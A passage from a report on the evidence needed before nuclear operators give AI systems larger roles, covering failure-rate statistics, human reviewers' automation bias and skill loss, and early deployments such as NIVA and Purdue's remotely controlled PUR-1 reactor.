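Old evidence is also less useful if the log does not separate false alarms from missed dangers, and Salako and Muhammad calculated how much this matters. Their example is a self-driving car's monitor, which either lets the car continue or intervenes. Before operation, the assessor is 90 per cent confident that the monitor meets a target of about one failure in ten billion decisions.

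Until the first failure, a log that does not record failure types supports exactly the same confidence as one that does. After that, the two can support very different conclusions. In one case, the monitor fails after about 900 billion correct decisions. An assessor who takes the type of failure into account then needs about ten trillion more correct decisions to regain 95 per cent confidence, roughly 1,000 times as many as an assessor who knows only that a failure occurred needs.

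If the assessor's starting beliefs are slightly weaker, no amount of further success is enough. This can happen when the monitor misses a danger and the assessor had not ruled out that an acceptable monitor would practically never miss one and that all its failures would be false alarms. In the worst case, only an unacceptable monitor would miss a danger, so later successes cannot make up for the miss. The assessor can avoid this by giving good reasons, such as the record of similar classifiers, to believe that even the best monitor occasionally makes both kinds of mistake.

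The factor of 1,000 is specific to this example and its extreme target, and would not apply to a weld model whose developers expect it to miss one defect in ten. A nuclear operator's log should also identify the model version and the conditions, so that the operator can separate the results later. The researchers add that their results hold only between significant updates or changes of environment. Even a perfect log therefore does not establish whether the evidence still applies after such a change.

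### What could show that a nuclear use is no worse

Experience most plausibly carries over when a locked model moves to a place the operator can control. Two factories might use the same X-ray equipment, settings, metal and weld thickness, and inspectors could compare their images before the move. In a sealed enclosure, the operator can install the same lamps and cameras as before. Showing that two such places are alike is much easier than showing that two cities have similar traffic.

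A model can fail more often at a new site even if difficult conditions are less common there. Suppose it fails once in 100 difficult cases and once in 1,000 ordinary ones. If 14 per cent of cases at the original site are difficult, it fails about 2.3 times in 1,000 overall. At the new site, 11 per cent of cases are difficult: 9 per cent in familiar ways, and 2 per cent because of a type of glare that makes the model fail once in 20 such cases. It would then fail about 2.8 times in 1,000. The operator therefore needs to look for unfamiliar conditions as well as count the familiar ones, and some trials at the new site are probably unavoidable.

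Developers can check an updated model by running the old and new versions on the same cases and examining every difference. If the new version makes no new mistakes in 2,995 representative cases, they can claim with 95 per cent confidence that it introduces a new mistake in at most one case in 1,000. This takes as many cases as testing the new version from the beginning. A smaller comparison can detect a large deterioration, but it could not justify 99 per cent confidence that rare failures are no more common than before. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to future work.

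Carrying experience over to a new role is harder still. Running an inspection model in the background on the next stage's inputs can help, provided that the operator judges its answers by the new role's definition of failure. Background running does not work for a robot that would act on its own decisions, because the operator cannot observe the consequences of commands that are never carried out. The operator would need trials with harmless material, which would produce new evidence rather than reuse the old.

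Drift will probably make future conditions slightly worse than past ones. Maintenance can limit this if engineers know how much wear, noise or dimming the model tolerates and replace parts before they reach that point. No sensible assessor would claim that conditions in an accident are no worse than in normal operation, so this method cannot transfer any confidence from normal operation to accidents.

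Evidence may carry over best when it does not depend on the AI. If a containment wall can withstand any force the robot arm can exert, a new model cannot make the arm break through it, so the evidence for the wall carries over completely as long as the motors and tools stay the same. Evidence about a monitor is harder to carry over because, as Zhao and colleagues note, the monitor's chance of success depends on which failures the AI produces. A monitor that caught nearly all of the old model's mistakes might miss more of the new model's, so the operator would have to test the monitor again with the new model.

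## Whether people catch the AI's errors in the early stages

Little experience carries over to a new role, site or model, so an operator that deploys an AI in phases has to rely on human checking at the start of almost every stage. The early stages are safe only if people are good at reviewing the AI's output, because the safeguard supporters cite is that a person reviews it before anything happens. Researchers have measured how well people do this many times, though mostly outside the nuclear industry.

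### What a supervisor needs

Adelard thinks supervision works only if the operator can tell when to step in and can then bring the system to a safe state. Its example is the safety driver in a self-driving car, who has to see that the car is driving dangerously while there is still time to brake.

People usually first notice an AI's error through a vague feeling that something may be wrong, which Adelard says depends greatly on their experience. They then have to confirm that there is an error and stop it from doing harm. Errors that are "plausible yet wrong", such as clearing a weld with a faint crack, are the hardest to catch because nothing about them prompts that feeling. A supervisor may also interrupt a good plan if an AI that plans its own actions starts with a move so unconventional that it looks like a failure.

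Rare errors are even harder to catch. The factory that makes 12,500 welds a year produces 25 with serious defects. A model that misses one defect in ten would wrongly clear two or three defective welds a year, so a radiographer who reviews every cleared image would look at about 5,000 images for each mistake.

Automation can also hide a fault in the plant. *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants* (Skraaning, 2024) lists this among many ways that automation can cause problems for operators. For example, if a pump gradually loses power, an automatic controller may run it harder to compensate. The operator then sees a normal water level until the pump reaches its limit.

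The time people have to catch an AI's error varies widely. A radiographer can spend another day examining a doubtful weld, but the supervisor of a robot arm may have half a second to prevent a collision. No one can reliably react that fast, so human supervision adds little protection against collisions at any stage of deployment.

The supervisor also needs the authority to overrule the AI and a fallback, such as returning to an earlier setting or finishing the job by hand. Adelard warns that organisations often put a person in the loop as a "liability sink", who takes the blame for AI problems that may be hard to spot or explain. It expects that in most nuclear uses a person will approve at least the key decisions. For more critical work, or while an AI is new, it suggests that the AI act only when someone asks it to.

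### Experiments in reactor simulators

Some useful nuclear evidence comes from a simpler kind of automation. *Experiments performed in Halden simulators* (Bye, 2020) describes tests of a computerised procedure system at a Norwegian research centre. The system shows operators each step of a procedure and automatically checks whether the plant meets the condition for that step. The researchers made this check fail in two ways. Participants noticed the error when the screen showed a red cross for a condition the plant met, but missed it when the screen showed a green tick for a condition the plant did not meet.

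This is expected, because people stop work and check the instruments when they see a red cross, but carry on when they see a green tick. A weld model can also raise false alarms, which a radiographer will probably catch, or miss defects, which is the dangerous kind of mistake.

The participants in that test were unlicensed operators in a training centre. In a follow-up study in a power plant's own training simulator, the crew checked everything, as the plant's rules required and as they had trained to do. This is encouraging, and a good reason not to assume that nuclear operators behave like volunteers in psychology experiments. But Bye gives no figures for either study, and asks how so much checking affects the crew's workload. Managers who buy an AI to save work will not want crews to check everything indefinitely.

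Other Halden research raises doubts about how long a checker stays independent. Some crews include a shift technical advisor to give independent advice. The advisor helped in certain circumstances but did not improve the crew's general performance. Bye suggests this was because the advisor became another member of the team and took on jobs from the shift supervisor. Advisors seemed to have a better overview when they watched the crew on video from another room. Someone who works alongside an AI every day may lose their independence in a similar way.

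Cho and Lee note in *Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants* that AI models already diagnose abnormal plant states well, but that there has been little discussion of how to present the results to operators. Halldale's *AI Comes to Nuclear Plant Operator Simulators* reports that the AI company Nuclearn will use data from GSE Solutions' plant simulators to develop decision support for operators. The same simulators could show how crews respond when the advice is wrong.

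### What wrong advice does to experts

Medicine has far more data, and a radiologist reading a mammogram does a job quite like a weld radiographer's. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

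| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The review cautions against applying these figures directly to daily practice, because the researchers invented the suggestions and made nearly a third of the later ones wrong.

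Experiments that also test people without AI show how much the advice helps or harms. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026), a paper about nuclear safety reviews, collects several of these. In one large randomised study, clinicians diagnosed patients from written descriptions. Compared with no AI, an accurate AI raised their accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, and a systematically biased one lowered it by 11.3 points. Taken at face value, these figures mean that clinicians would still gain on average if the advice was biased in fewer than about a fifth of cases. But an average gain may not be good enough for a nuclear plant if the losses fall on the few cases that matter most.

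Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) reports a similar imbalance among 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. Each participant judged how urgently ten patients needed care, with different kinds of AI help or none. Accurate AI predictions improved their performance by 50 to 60 per cent, while the least accurate predictions worsened it by more than 100 per cent.

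Explanations did not solve the problem in either study. The nursing participants could see notes on the relevant patient data, but the notes had little effect compared with the AI's prediction. In the study that Stein describes, biased advice still lowered clinicians' accuracy by 9.1 points when it came with an explanation, which was not a statistically significant improvement over biased advice alone. By contrast, *Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?* found that detailed explanations improved the diagnosis of spacecraft faults, particularly when the evidence was unclear. An operator would have to test whether explanations help its own staff before counting them as a safeguard.

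Some experts are much harder to mislead. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compared nine studies that found automation bias (relying too much on automated advice) with four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers who knew little about the task and had no stake in it. When experts did tasks from their own jobs, the bias was much weaker or absent. MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* likewise reports that wrong advice about skin disease did not mislead clinicians, although non-experts tended to defer to the AI.

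In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples, saw an AI's estimate and could then revise their own. In 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of an important threshold only 67 times. Switching corrected a mistake in 29 of those cases and replaced a correct answer with a wrong one in the other 38, or about 7 per cent of all assessments. Time pressure did not make these errors more common, but it made them larger.

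For a trained inspector doing familiar work, 7 per cent is probably a better estimate than the steep drop among the radiologists. Even that would matter, because ONR and the Environment Agency put human inspectors' detection rate at only around 90 per cent already.

Operators cannot establish whether their staff will catch the AI's errors just by asking them. Stein describes pilots who said they would not shut down an engine because of a false automated alert, but then did so in a simulator. Adding a second reviewer may not help much. In another experiment Stein cites, teams were no better than individuals at spotting problems the automation had failed to flag.

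### How poor checking makes the AI look better

Errors that nobody notices never enter the operating record. If the supervisor isn't paying attention, the AI can therefore look more reliable than it is, and the operator may give it a larger role.

In a hypothetical set of 100 defective welds, a model finds 80 and wrongly clears 20. A radiographer who knows the model's answers then reviews the cleared images. The factory's staff learn of a missed defect only if the radiographer catches it.

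| Missed defects the radiographer catches | Defects on record | Model's apparent detection rate | Defects that reach the plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 98 | 82% | 2 |
| 10 | 90 | 89% | 10 |
| 5 | 85 | 94% | 15 |
| 0 | 80 | 100% | 20 |

The model is equally good in every row, but its record looks better when the radiographer is less careful. If the operator moves any model that appears to find at least 90 per cent of defects to the next stage, this model will advance only if the radiographer is careless.

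Careful checking can also mislead the operator, as with the expert panel that caught most of an inspection model's misses. In the top row of the table, the final decisions are right for 98 of the 100 defects, so only 2 defects reach the plant. If the operator then removes the radiographer, that number will rise to 20.

The second problem is easy to fix. The software can save the model's answer and version number before anyone sees the answer. The operator can then count how often the model would have been wrong on its own, at least for the defects that somebody eventually found.

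Finding the remaining errors takes more work. The radiographer could record a judgement before seeing the model's answer, as the inspection panel does with its provisional decision, but this does not stop people from changing their minds afterwards. The tissue experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* made their own estimates first and still abandoned 38 correct answers, which the researchers could count because they had the original estimates.

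The operator can also plant test cases. Suppose it adds 20 images of known defects to the year's work, falsely marked as cleared, and the radiographer catches ten. If the radiographer catches the model's real misses at the same rate, ten recorded misses would suggest about 20 in total. But with so few planted images, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 27 to 73 per cent, so the total could be from 14 to 37. The planted defects also have to be as hard to see as the ones the model misses, and nobody has a complete collection of those.

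Unnoticed errors also weaken claims that rest on failure-free operation. If an AI fails with probability *p* on each demand, and people notice a fraction *d* of its failures, the chance of *n* demands without a noticed failure is

(1 − *pd*)^*n*

To claim no more than one failure in 1,000 demands, at 95 per cent confidence, the operator needs 2,995 demands with no observed failure if people notice every failure. It needs 5,990 if they notice half, and about 15,000 if they notice one in five. If they never notice a certain kind of failure, no number of demands is enough.

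Needless interventions make the AI look worse than it is if they are logged as failures. For example, a supervisor might stop a robot that was about to do something odd but safe. Somebody has to work out afterwards what would have happened without the intervention.

The way people work may give an earlier warning than the errors they catch. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) used a simulated formaldehyde plant to identify some measures of operators' behaviour that helped predict how well they responded to alarms. A nuclear operator could try something similar by tracking how long radiographers look at images the AI has cleared. If that time falls month after month, the radiographers may have stopped looking properly.

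### Losing the skill to check

Adelard thinks operators can take responsibility for an AI's output only if they can, in a sense, do the task themselves. The longer the AI does most of the work, the less practice they get.

Suppose the weld factory moves to a stage where the radiographer reviews only the images that the model flags and 5 per cent of the rest. If the model flags 300 images a year, the radiographer's workload falls from 12,500 images a year to about 900. If the model misses one defect in ten, the radiographer would see a missed defect about once every eight years, which is probably too rarely for anyone to stay good at finding them.

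New recruits may never learn the skill. *The Psychology of Learning from Machines* (2026) describes a study in which students who practised with generative AI did better than their classmates during practice. In exams without AI, they did 17 per cent worse than students who had never used it. A radiographer who learns to inspect welds with an AI from the first day is in a similar position to those students, although weld inspection is very different from an exam.

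Stein warns that an organisation can keep reviewing as many documents as before while losing the ability to find errors in them. The paper's remedies include regular exercises in which people do the review by hand. In aviation training, exposing trainees to deliberate automation failures worked better than warning them that failures were possible, although it did not eliminate automation bias. An operator should probably count the manual review exercises as part of the cost of the AI, because the safety case depends on the skills they maintain.

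### Distrust and the cost of overruling

The participants in the 2023 sandbox recommended a "spirit of distrust" but recognised that people tend to trust technology, so this distrust may be hard to keep up.

Too much distrust is also a problem. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US military academy at West Point with the general public and found that both groups rejected correct advice from an AI more often than they followed wrong advice. A radiographer who dismisses a weld model's correct report of a crack lets a bad weld into the plant. Radiographers therefore have more reason to distrust the model when it finds no crack than when it reports one.

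The sandbox participants' concern that operators might eventually have to justify overruling the AI seems well founded. Requiring a reason is sensible, because an operator who ignores good advice can cause an accident, but if overruling the AI takes a written explanation and agreeing takes one click, tired people will agree more often. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, and when they viewed AI more favourably.

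One way to remove this imbalance would be to ask people for a short reason in a random sample of cases, whether or not they agreed with the AI. The reason should refer to the image or the instrument reading, because "the AI cleared it" doesn't show that the person checked. Stein also cites experiments in which people made fewer errors when they felt personally accountable for the result, while merely following a procedure did not give the same protection. This may be why the crew in the power plant's training simulator did so well, since they had practised checking and also had rules that required it.

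### The AI as a check on people

An AI can also catch human mistakes. Adelard suggests running one alongside an operator and raising an alert when the two disagree. An AI does not get bored and gives the same answer to the same input, so this check could be particularly useful for frequent or monotonous work. Adelard expects the operator to still make the final decision.

Some evidence suggests that this kind of help works. The tissue experts corrected 29 of their own mistakes after seeing the AI's estimate. Stein describes a chest pain trial in which the language model GPT-4 helped raise clinicians' accuracy from 47 to 65 per cent for one group of patients and from 63 to 80 per cent for another. In the nuclear field, *Effects of Using a Diagnostic Rule-Based Expert System* reports an older experiment on a full-scale reactor simulator at Halden, in which operators diagnosed faults better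 with an early form of AI, a program that followed rules written by experts.

The arithmetic also favours pairing an inspector with a model. If an inspector working alone finds 90 of 100 defects, a model that also finds 90 per cent, and whose mistakes are independent of the inspector's, would flag nine of the ten that the inspector missed. If the inspector accepts two-thirds of those alerts, the total rises to 96. The inspector might become less careful because the model is there, but the pair would do worse than the inspector originally did alone only if the inspector found fewer than 75 defects unaided. The benefit is smaller if both tend to miss the same defects, which is likely if inspectors labelled the training images.

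Adelard warns that people may come to rely on the AI to find their mistakes, trust it with the whole task and lose their own skills. The operator can reduce these risks by having the inspector finish before the model's answer appears. That order also gives the operator separate results for the inspector and the model, which it will need when deciding whether to give the model a larger role. But it saves no inspection time, so managers who bought the AI to cut costs will want to move on to the next stage.

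## What nuclear use of AI has shown so far

Before giving an AI a larger role, an operator needs to know how often the AI was wrong on inputs like those it would receive in that role. Few nuclear uses of AI could have produced a record of those errors by the end of 2026. ONR reported in April that the nuclear industry had only limited examples of AI in operational use, particularly in support of safety-related functions. In the United States, one of the most visible launches of the year was a document search tool.

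### Searching and sorting documents

The American company Atomic Canyon built the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) with several industry organisations. Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026) reported in August that NIVA was becoming available across the US fleet to plants that belong to those organisations. According to World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet*, one of NIVA's two assistants uses regulatory guides, industry standards and technical reports to answer plain-language questions, and the other deals with operating experience. The underlying software can also search a plant's private servers.

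NIVA finds and explains information, which does not require access to plant controls. It has the lowest level of authority because the worker who asks the question decides what to do with the answer.

Nuclear Engineering International reports that the industry piloted the assistants for six months before the general launch. One early user was Constellation Energy, which operates 21 reactors at 12 plants and generates about a third of US nuclear power. The trial was large, but its size and length don't show how often the assistants' answers were wrong. An operator would need to know that, and someone would have to check a sample of the answers to find out.

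The more worrying error is missing a relevant document. Suppose an engineer asks whether other plants have had trouble with a certain valve, and NIVA finds only two of the five relevant reports. The answer looks fine, so the engineer has no reason to keep searching. To measure how often this happens, experts could take 50 old investigations for which they already know all the relevant reports and count how many NIVA finds. A good result could justify relying on NIVA for similar searches, but it would not show whether AI can inspect a weld or control a pump. Critics who regard paperwork as safety work would see even relying on it for searches as a significant step.

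Suitable tests may be in development. Nuclear News' *Blue Wave recognized with IAEA innovation award* mentions that Atomic Canyon and the US government's Idaho National Laboratory began working together on AI benchmarks in 2025 because the industry lacked standard ones.

A model's work is easier to check when it sorts reports than when it answers open questions, because each report needs only a category. *The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin* (Theos, Lau and colleagues, 2026) mentions that the utility Exelon trained a language model on past incident reports to identify how equipment fails. The NRC is working with French and German organisations on a method for evaluating similar tools, with experts involved throughout. The American example is the classification of event reports.

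If a plant later wanted a model to close minor reports without anyone reading them, it would mainly need to know what share of serious reports the model would also close. The plant could measure this while people still read every report, as long as it saved the model's answers.

### Forecasts that plants can check

Some AI forecasts are easy to check because operators soon see what happened. One example is ThermalLimits.ai, software from Blue Wave AI Labs that forecasts how close a boiling water reactor will come to its thermal limits. These limits restrict how much power the fuel in each part of the core may produce, so that it does not overheat. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear body, gave Blue Wave and two utilities, Constellation and Southern Nuclear, its 2025 innovation award for this work.

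The plant's monitoring system calculates the real margins during operation, so a computer can compare them with the forecasts without anyone labelling images or judging written answers. One forecast an hour would give 8,760 comparisons a year for each reactor, but conditions change slowly, so neighbouring hours are not really separate tests.

A forecast is dangerous when it overestimates how far the reactor will be from a limit, because engineers might then plan to run it with too little margin. But they would probably see the margin shrinking on the monitoring system in time to reduce power. A record of these errors over several fuel cycles could justify giving the forecasts more weight in planning. It could not justify using them to shut the reactor down during an accident, because the record would come from normal operation.

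The award itself is not an error rate, and an operator would still have to examine the forecast errors at its own reactors.

### The Purdue reactor experiment

An experiment at Purdue University in Indiana gave computers much more authority. Computers in Idaho adjusted the power of Purdue's reactor, PUR-1, through a cloud service in Virginia, and nobody at the reactor moved a control rod by hand. Idaho National Laboratory announced the experiment in *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (2026). Patel (2026) described it as a first for the United States in *Purdue Nuclear Reactor Test Demonstrates Remote, Automated Power Control*, an article in the trade magazine POWER.

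PUR-1 is a very small research reactor. It produces at most 10 kilowatts of heat, about as much as four electric kettles. A large power reactor produces around 300,000 times more.

The computers moved an auxiliary rod, not any of the reactor's three control rods. Theos and colleagues describe the auxiliary rod as a set of indium foils sealed in plastic at the end of an aluminium arm. Moving it changes the nuclear reaction slightly. The rod belongs to a separate test rig with its own controller. Data leave the reactor's control system through a one-way link, and the computers can send commands only to the test rig. The reactor's safety systems could override the experiment at any time.

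Only part of the experiment used AI. The researchers first used what Idaho National Laboratory calls a digital control loop, which adjusted the power automatically. They then added a reinforcement learning model, a kind of AI that learns by trial and error which actions score well. The aim was to hold the power steady by smoothing out small fluctuations.

Theos and colleagues describe three controllers for the rod. The first uses reinforcement learning. The second is a standard industrial controller that responds to the gap between measured and target power. The third predicts how the reactor will respond and chooses a movement that keeps power, reactivity (the strength of the push on the nuclear reaction) and the rate of power change within set limits. The second and third are established kinds of control engineering, so an operator could not use their successes as evidence for the AI.

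Idaho National Laboratory did not say in its announcement how long the runs lasted or how closely the power followed its target, so nobody can calculate a failure rate. Even a faultless week would be weak evidence on its own. By Littlewood and Strigini's reasoning, an observer who started with no other knowledge would then see only a 50% chance of a second faultless week.

The experiment is better evidence for the design around the AI. It put an AI in charge of something that affects a real reactor, without making the reactor's safety depend on the AI. The strong wall around a robotic glovebox follows the same idea. The experiment belongs in the high-autonomy, low-consequence part of the chart from the British, American and Canadian regulators.

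That also limits what the AI could show about controlling a power reactor. In an earlier five-hour experiment, the water near the top of PUR-1's pool warmed by only about one degree. In a power reactor, the fuel and coolant heat up strongly as power rises, which changes the nuclear reaction. An AI that has only adjusted PUR-1 slightly with a weak rod has had little exposure to this effect.

### What PUR-1's digital twin got wrong

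The Purdue team has published much more about its digital twin, a set of computer models that runs alongside the reactor and estimates what its instruments cannot measure. One of these models estimates how neutrons are distributed in the core. The most detailed simulation is too slow to use during operation, so the team trained a fast model on the results of about 2,500 simulation runs. The team then compared the simulation and the fast model with measurements from gold foils, which become radioactive when neutrons hit them.

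| Comparison | Average difference |
|---|---|
| Detailed simulation and gold-foil measurements | 6.8% |
| Fast trained model and detailed simulation | 3.6% |
| Fast trained model and gold-foil measurements | 17.8% |
| Power predicted by the whole digital twin and measured power | 9.2% |

The fast model looked about five times more accurate when tested against the simulation than against the real reactor. The comparison is a little unfair because the foils were at the edge of the core, where the model was weaker. But a developer who had tested the model only against the simulation would have greatly overestimated its accuracy there.

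The 9.2 per cent figure comes from a test in which operators twice took a real reactor from zero to 10 per cent power, then to 65 per cent and back to zero. It therefore covers start-up and shutdown as well as steady running, but it measures how well the twin predicted the power, not how well a controller held it. An average error of 9 per cent may be good enough to help an operator see where the power is heading, but a controller that has to stay close to a limit would need a wide margin.

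The team also ran into problems that a simulation might easily have left out. The ultrasonic sensor that tracked the auxiliary rod picked up reflections from nearby objects and sometimes gave false positions, so the researchers filtered the signal and moved the sensor. They also found that models trained on old or simulated data become unreliable when the reactor operates outside the conditions covered by those data, so operators have to reassess the models periodically.

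Remote control makes the communication link another possible source of failure. Encrypted data took about 0.39 seconds of each one-second cycle to travel from the reactor to the twin. The predictions were still ready in time, but the three-dimensional picture of the core sometimes appeared late.

The Purdue team has also completed a semi-autonomous control design that relies more on AI. Chatzidakis (2026), who leads the project, described it in a March presentation. Trained models first identify the reactor's state. Fixed rules then restrict the available control actions, another model forecasts the result of each one, and a scoring system picks the best. The system rules out any action forecast to break a safety limit.

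The fixed rules are a strong safeguard because they do not depend on the forecast being right. The last check does depend on it, so the system could select a dangerous action if the forecasting model wrongly predicts that the action is harmless. Chatzidakis also notes that a shortage of abnormal data can limit how well such models detect trouble.

PUR-1 would be a good place to collect the missing evidence. The researchers could run one fixed version of the AI for several months, deliberately disturb the reactor slightly, and record every time the power strayed too far from its target. Good results could support using a stronger rod at PUR-1, but a different reactor would need its own trials.

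### Other trials and plans

In February 2026, Argonne National Laboratory (2026), another US government laboratory, was still working with the NRC to take an AI system through a full regulatory review while testing it at an experimental facility. This work could reveal more than the British sandboxes did, because the reviewers have a working system to examine. If they ask how often it fails in certain conditions, the researchers can measure it. A successful review would show that it is possible to write an acceptable safety case for one AI system. Other applicants could then copy the method, but not the test results.

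Argonne has also tested PRO-AID, a tool that detects faults, such as a biased sensor or a failing cooling system, by comparing a plant's measurements with a physical model. It alerts people and leaves the response to them. Argonne called a test at its Mechanisms Engineering Test Loop successful, but its announcement gave no detection or false alarm rates.

In a test loop, unlike a working plant, researchers can create faults whenever they like. If they introduced 59 separate faults and PRO-AID found all of them, they could claim with 95 per cent confidence that it finds at least 95 per cent of faults of those kinds. A reactor might take decades to produce 59 such faults by itself. The operator would still have to show that faults in the loop resemble those in its own plant, which is probably easier for a biased sensor than for a complicated cooling failure.

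*Agentic Physical AI toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems* (Lee, Roy and colleagues, 2025) also applies AI to reactor control, as a case study for a model specialised in energy. Such a controller would naturally be tested first in a simulator. But if it succeeded in all of 2,000 simulated runs, for example, this would support a claim of no more than about one failure in 670 runs, at 95 per cent confidence, and only for conditions that the simulator reproduces well. The gold-foil results from Purdue are a reason to be careful about assuming that a simulator reproduces real conditions well.

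A much more ambitious trial is planned. POWER Magazine's *Nuclear Power Direct* (2026) reported in February that Idaho National Laboratory had teamed up with the chip company Nvidia on Prometheus, which is meant to include the first demonstration of an autonomous reactor driven by AI. The US government has put $60 million into the three-year project, which also aims to speed up reactor design, licensing and construction. Controlling a whole reactor instead of a weak auxiliary rod would give the AI more authority and, depending on the reactor, make a failure more serious. The Purdue results published so far would not justify that step on their own, so the project will have to rely on the protection around the AI or collect much more evidence first.

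### The British sandbox of 2025–26

The second British sandbox examined weld proposals from Rolls-Royce Submarines and the company building the Hinkley Point C power station, and waste proposals from Sellafield and Nuclear Restoration Services, which both clean up old nuclear sites. Participants met online for two-hour and half-day sessions, then in person for one-day meetings. They discussed draft safety arguments and the evidence each would need, so the sandbox produced no operating record.

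ONR limited the sandbox to narrow models that do not change in service, so the findings do not cover the reinforcement learning used at Purdue or the generative AI behind NIVA. An American developer could not cite the findings as evidence that British regulators would accept either technology.

The proposals were at different stages of development. The sludge model would advise operators how full to fill a waste container. Its developers had not yet collected any training data, but they planned to film drops of materials whose properties they knew. They had followed good practice by setting their target, two correct drops in every three, before seeing any results.

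This target is stricter than it looks. If the model is right about each drop with probability *r*, and its mistakes are independent, the chance of at least two correct drops in a set is

3*r*² − 2*r*³

A model that is right 90 per cent of the time would miss the target in 2.8 per cent of sets, or about one in 36. If the target applies to every set, the developers will need either a much better model or a stated failure rate that they can accept. The calculation also assumes that the model's errors are independent, which is doubtful because the model may well make the same error on three drops of the same sludge filmed by the same camera.

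The waste-sorting model's measured detection rate of about 80 per cent is well below what it would need to replace the people who now pick out the items. A model with this rate would have only about a 1 in 650 chance of passing the test for a 90 per cent rate, which requires finding 29 items in a row.

Waste sorting has an unusual advantage because the existing manual method has no known errors. If staff kept using it during a trial, they could reliably check the AI's answers and identify any items it missed. Weld inspectors cannot provide such a reliable check because they miss about one defect in ten. To show that the AI finds at least 99 per cent of the relevant items, the operator would need to test it on 299 of them with no misses. That may be practical at a site with a lot of old waste.

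The weld proposal's target of 90 per cent detection could also lead to a useful record. In the hypothetical factory with 25 serious defects a year, 29 defects would turn up in about 14 months. Radiographers would have to keep reviewing every image, and a second inspection method would have to find defects that both they and the AI missed.

The operators have strong financial reasons to continue. ONR roughly estimates that AI weld inspection could save £20 million for a typical new power station, and Sellafield has published a possible saving of £100 million to £500 million for the sludge work. Both savings depend on the systems working well enough to use.

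ONR thinks each application will have to define its own evidence requirements for now. It also advises operators to consider from the start whether they could adjust a facility as they learn more about the AI. A good record will bring little practical benefit if the first system's design prevents anyone from removing unnecessary checks later. The short timetable kept the project from examining other uses or involving more suppliers. ONR plans to review progress with the operators in early 2027, which may show whether any of them has moved from discussion to a trial.

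### The US regulator's plans

The NRC is rewriting its AI strategy. FedScoop's *NRC to reformulate its AI strategy amid OCIO reorg, other changes* reported in September 2026 that the new version would appear within months and set goals for 2027 and beyond. Caroline Carusone, the agency's chief AI officer, wants to judge success by whether inspectors spend less time on administration and reviewers find information faster, rather than by the number of tools deployed.

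The NRC has been cautious so far. Its latest inventory lists four AI uses, including Microsoft's Copilot and SimplifAI, a tool the agency built. Staff may learn from these uses when to trust a language model and how to check its output, which would help them assess an operator's documents. These uses provide no evidence about AI that inspects or controls a plant.

The NRC has also reviewed its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides to see whether they cover operators' possible uses of AI. In a report published in October 2024, it found them generally sufficient, though some areas might need clearer guidance. Like ONR's similar finding, this allows for applications of AI but does not approve any particular system.

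Carusone told the September workshop that the NRC needs to understand what an operator's AI does, how it could fail and what evidence there is. The five levels of autonomy in the agency's 2023 plan did not specify how much evidence an operator would need to move from one level to the next. The new strategy could start to fill that gap, but FedScoop's account suggests it will focus mainly on the agency's own work.

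Other parts of the US government want to speed up licensing. Argonne is developing a system in which AI agents represent the applicant and the regulator and exchange information automatically. This may well reduce delays, but the NRC would need to make sure that its own experts still examine the evidence, especially when the plant itself uses AI.
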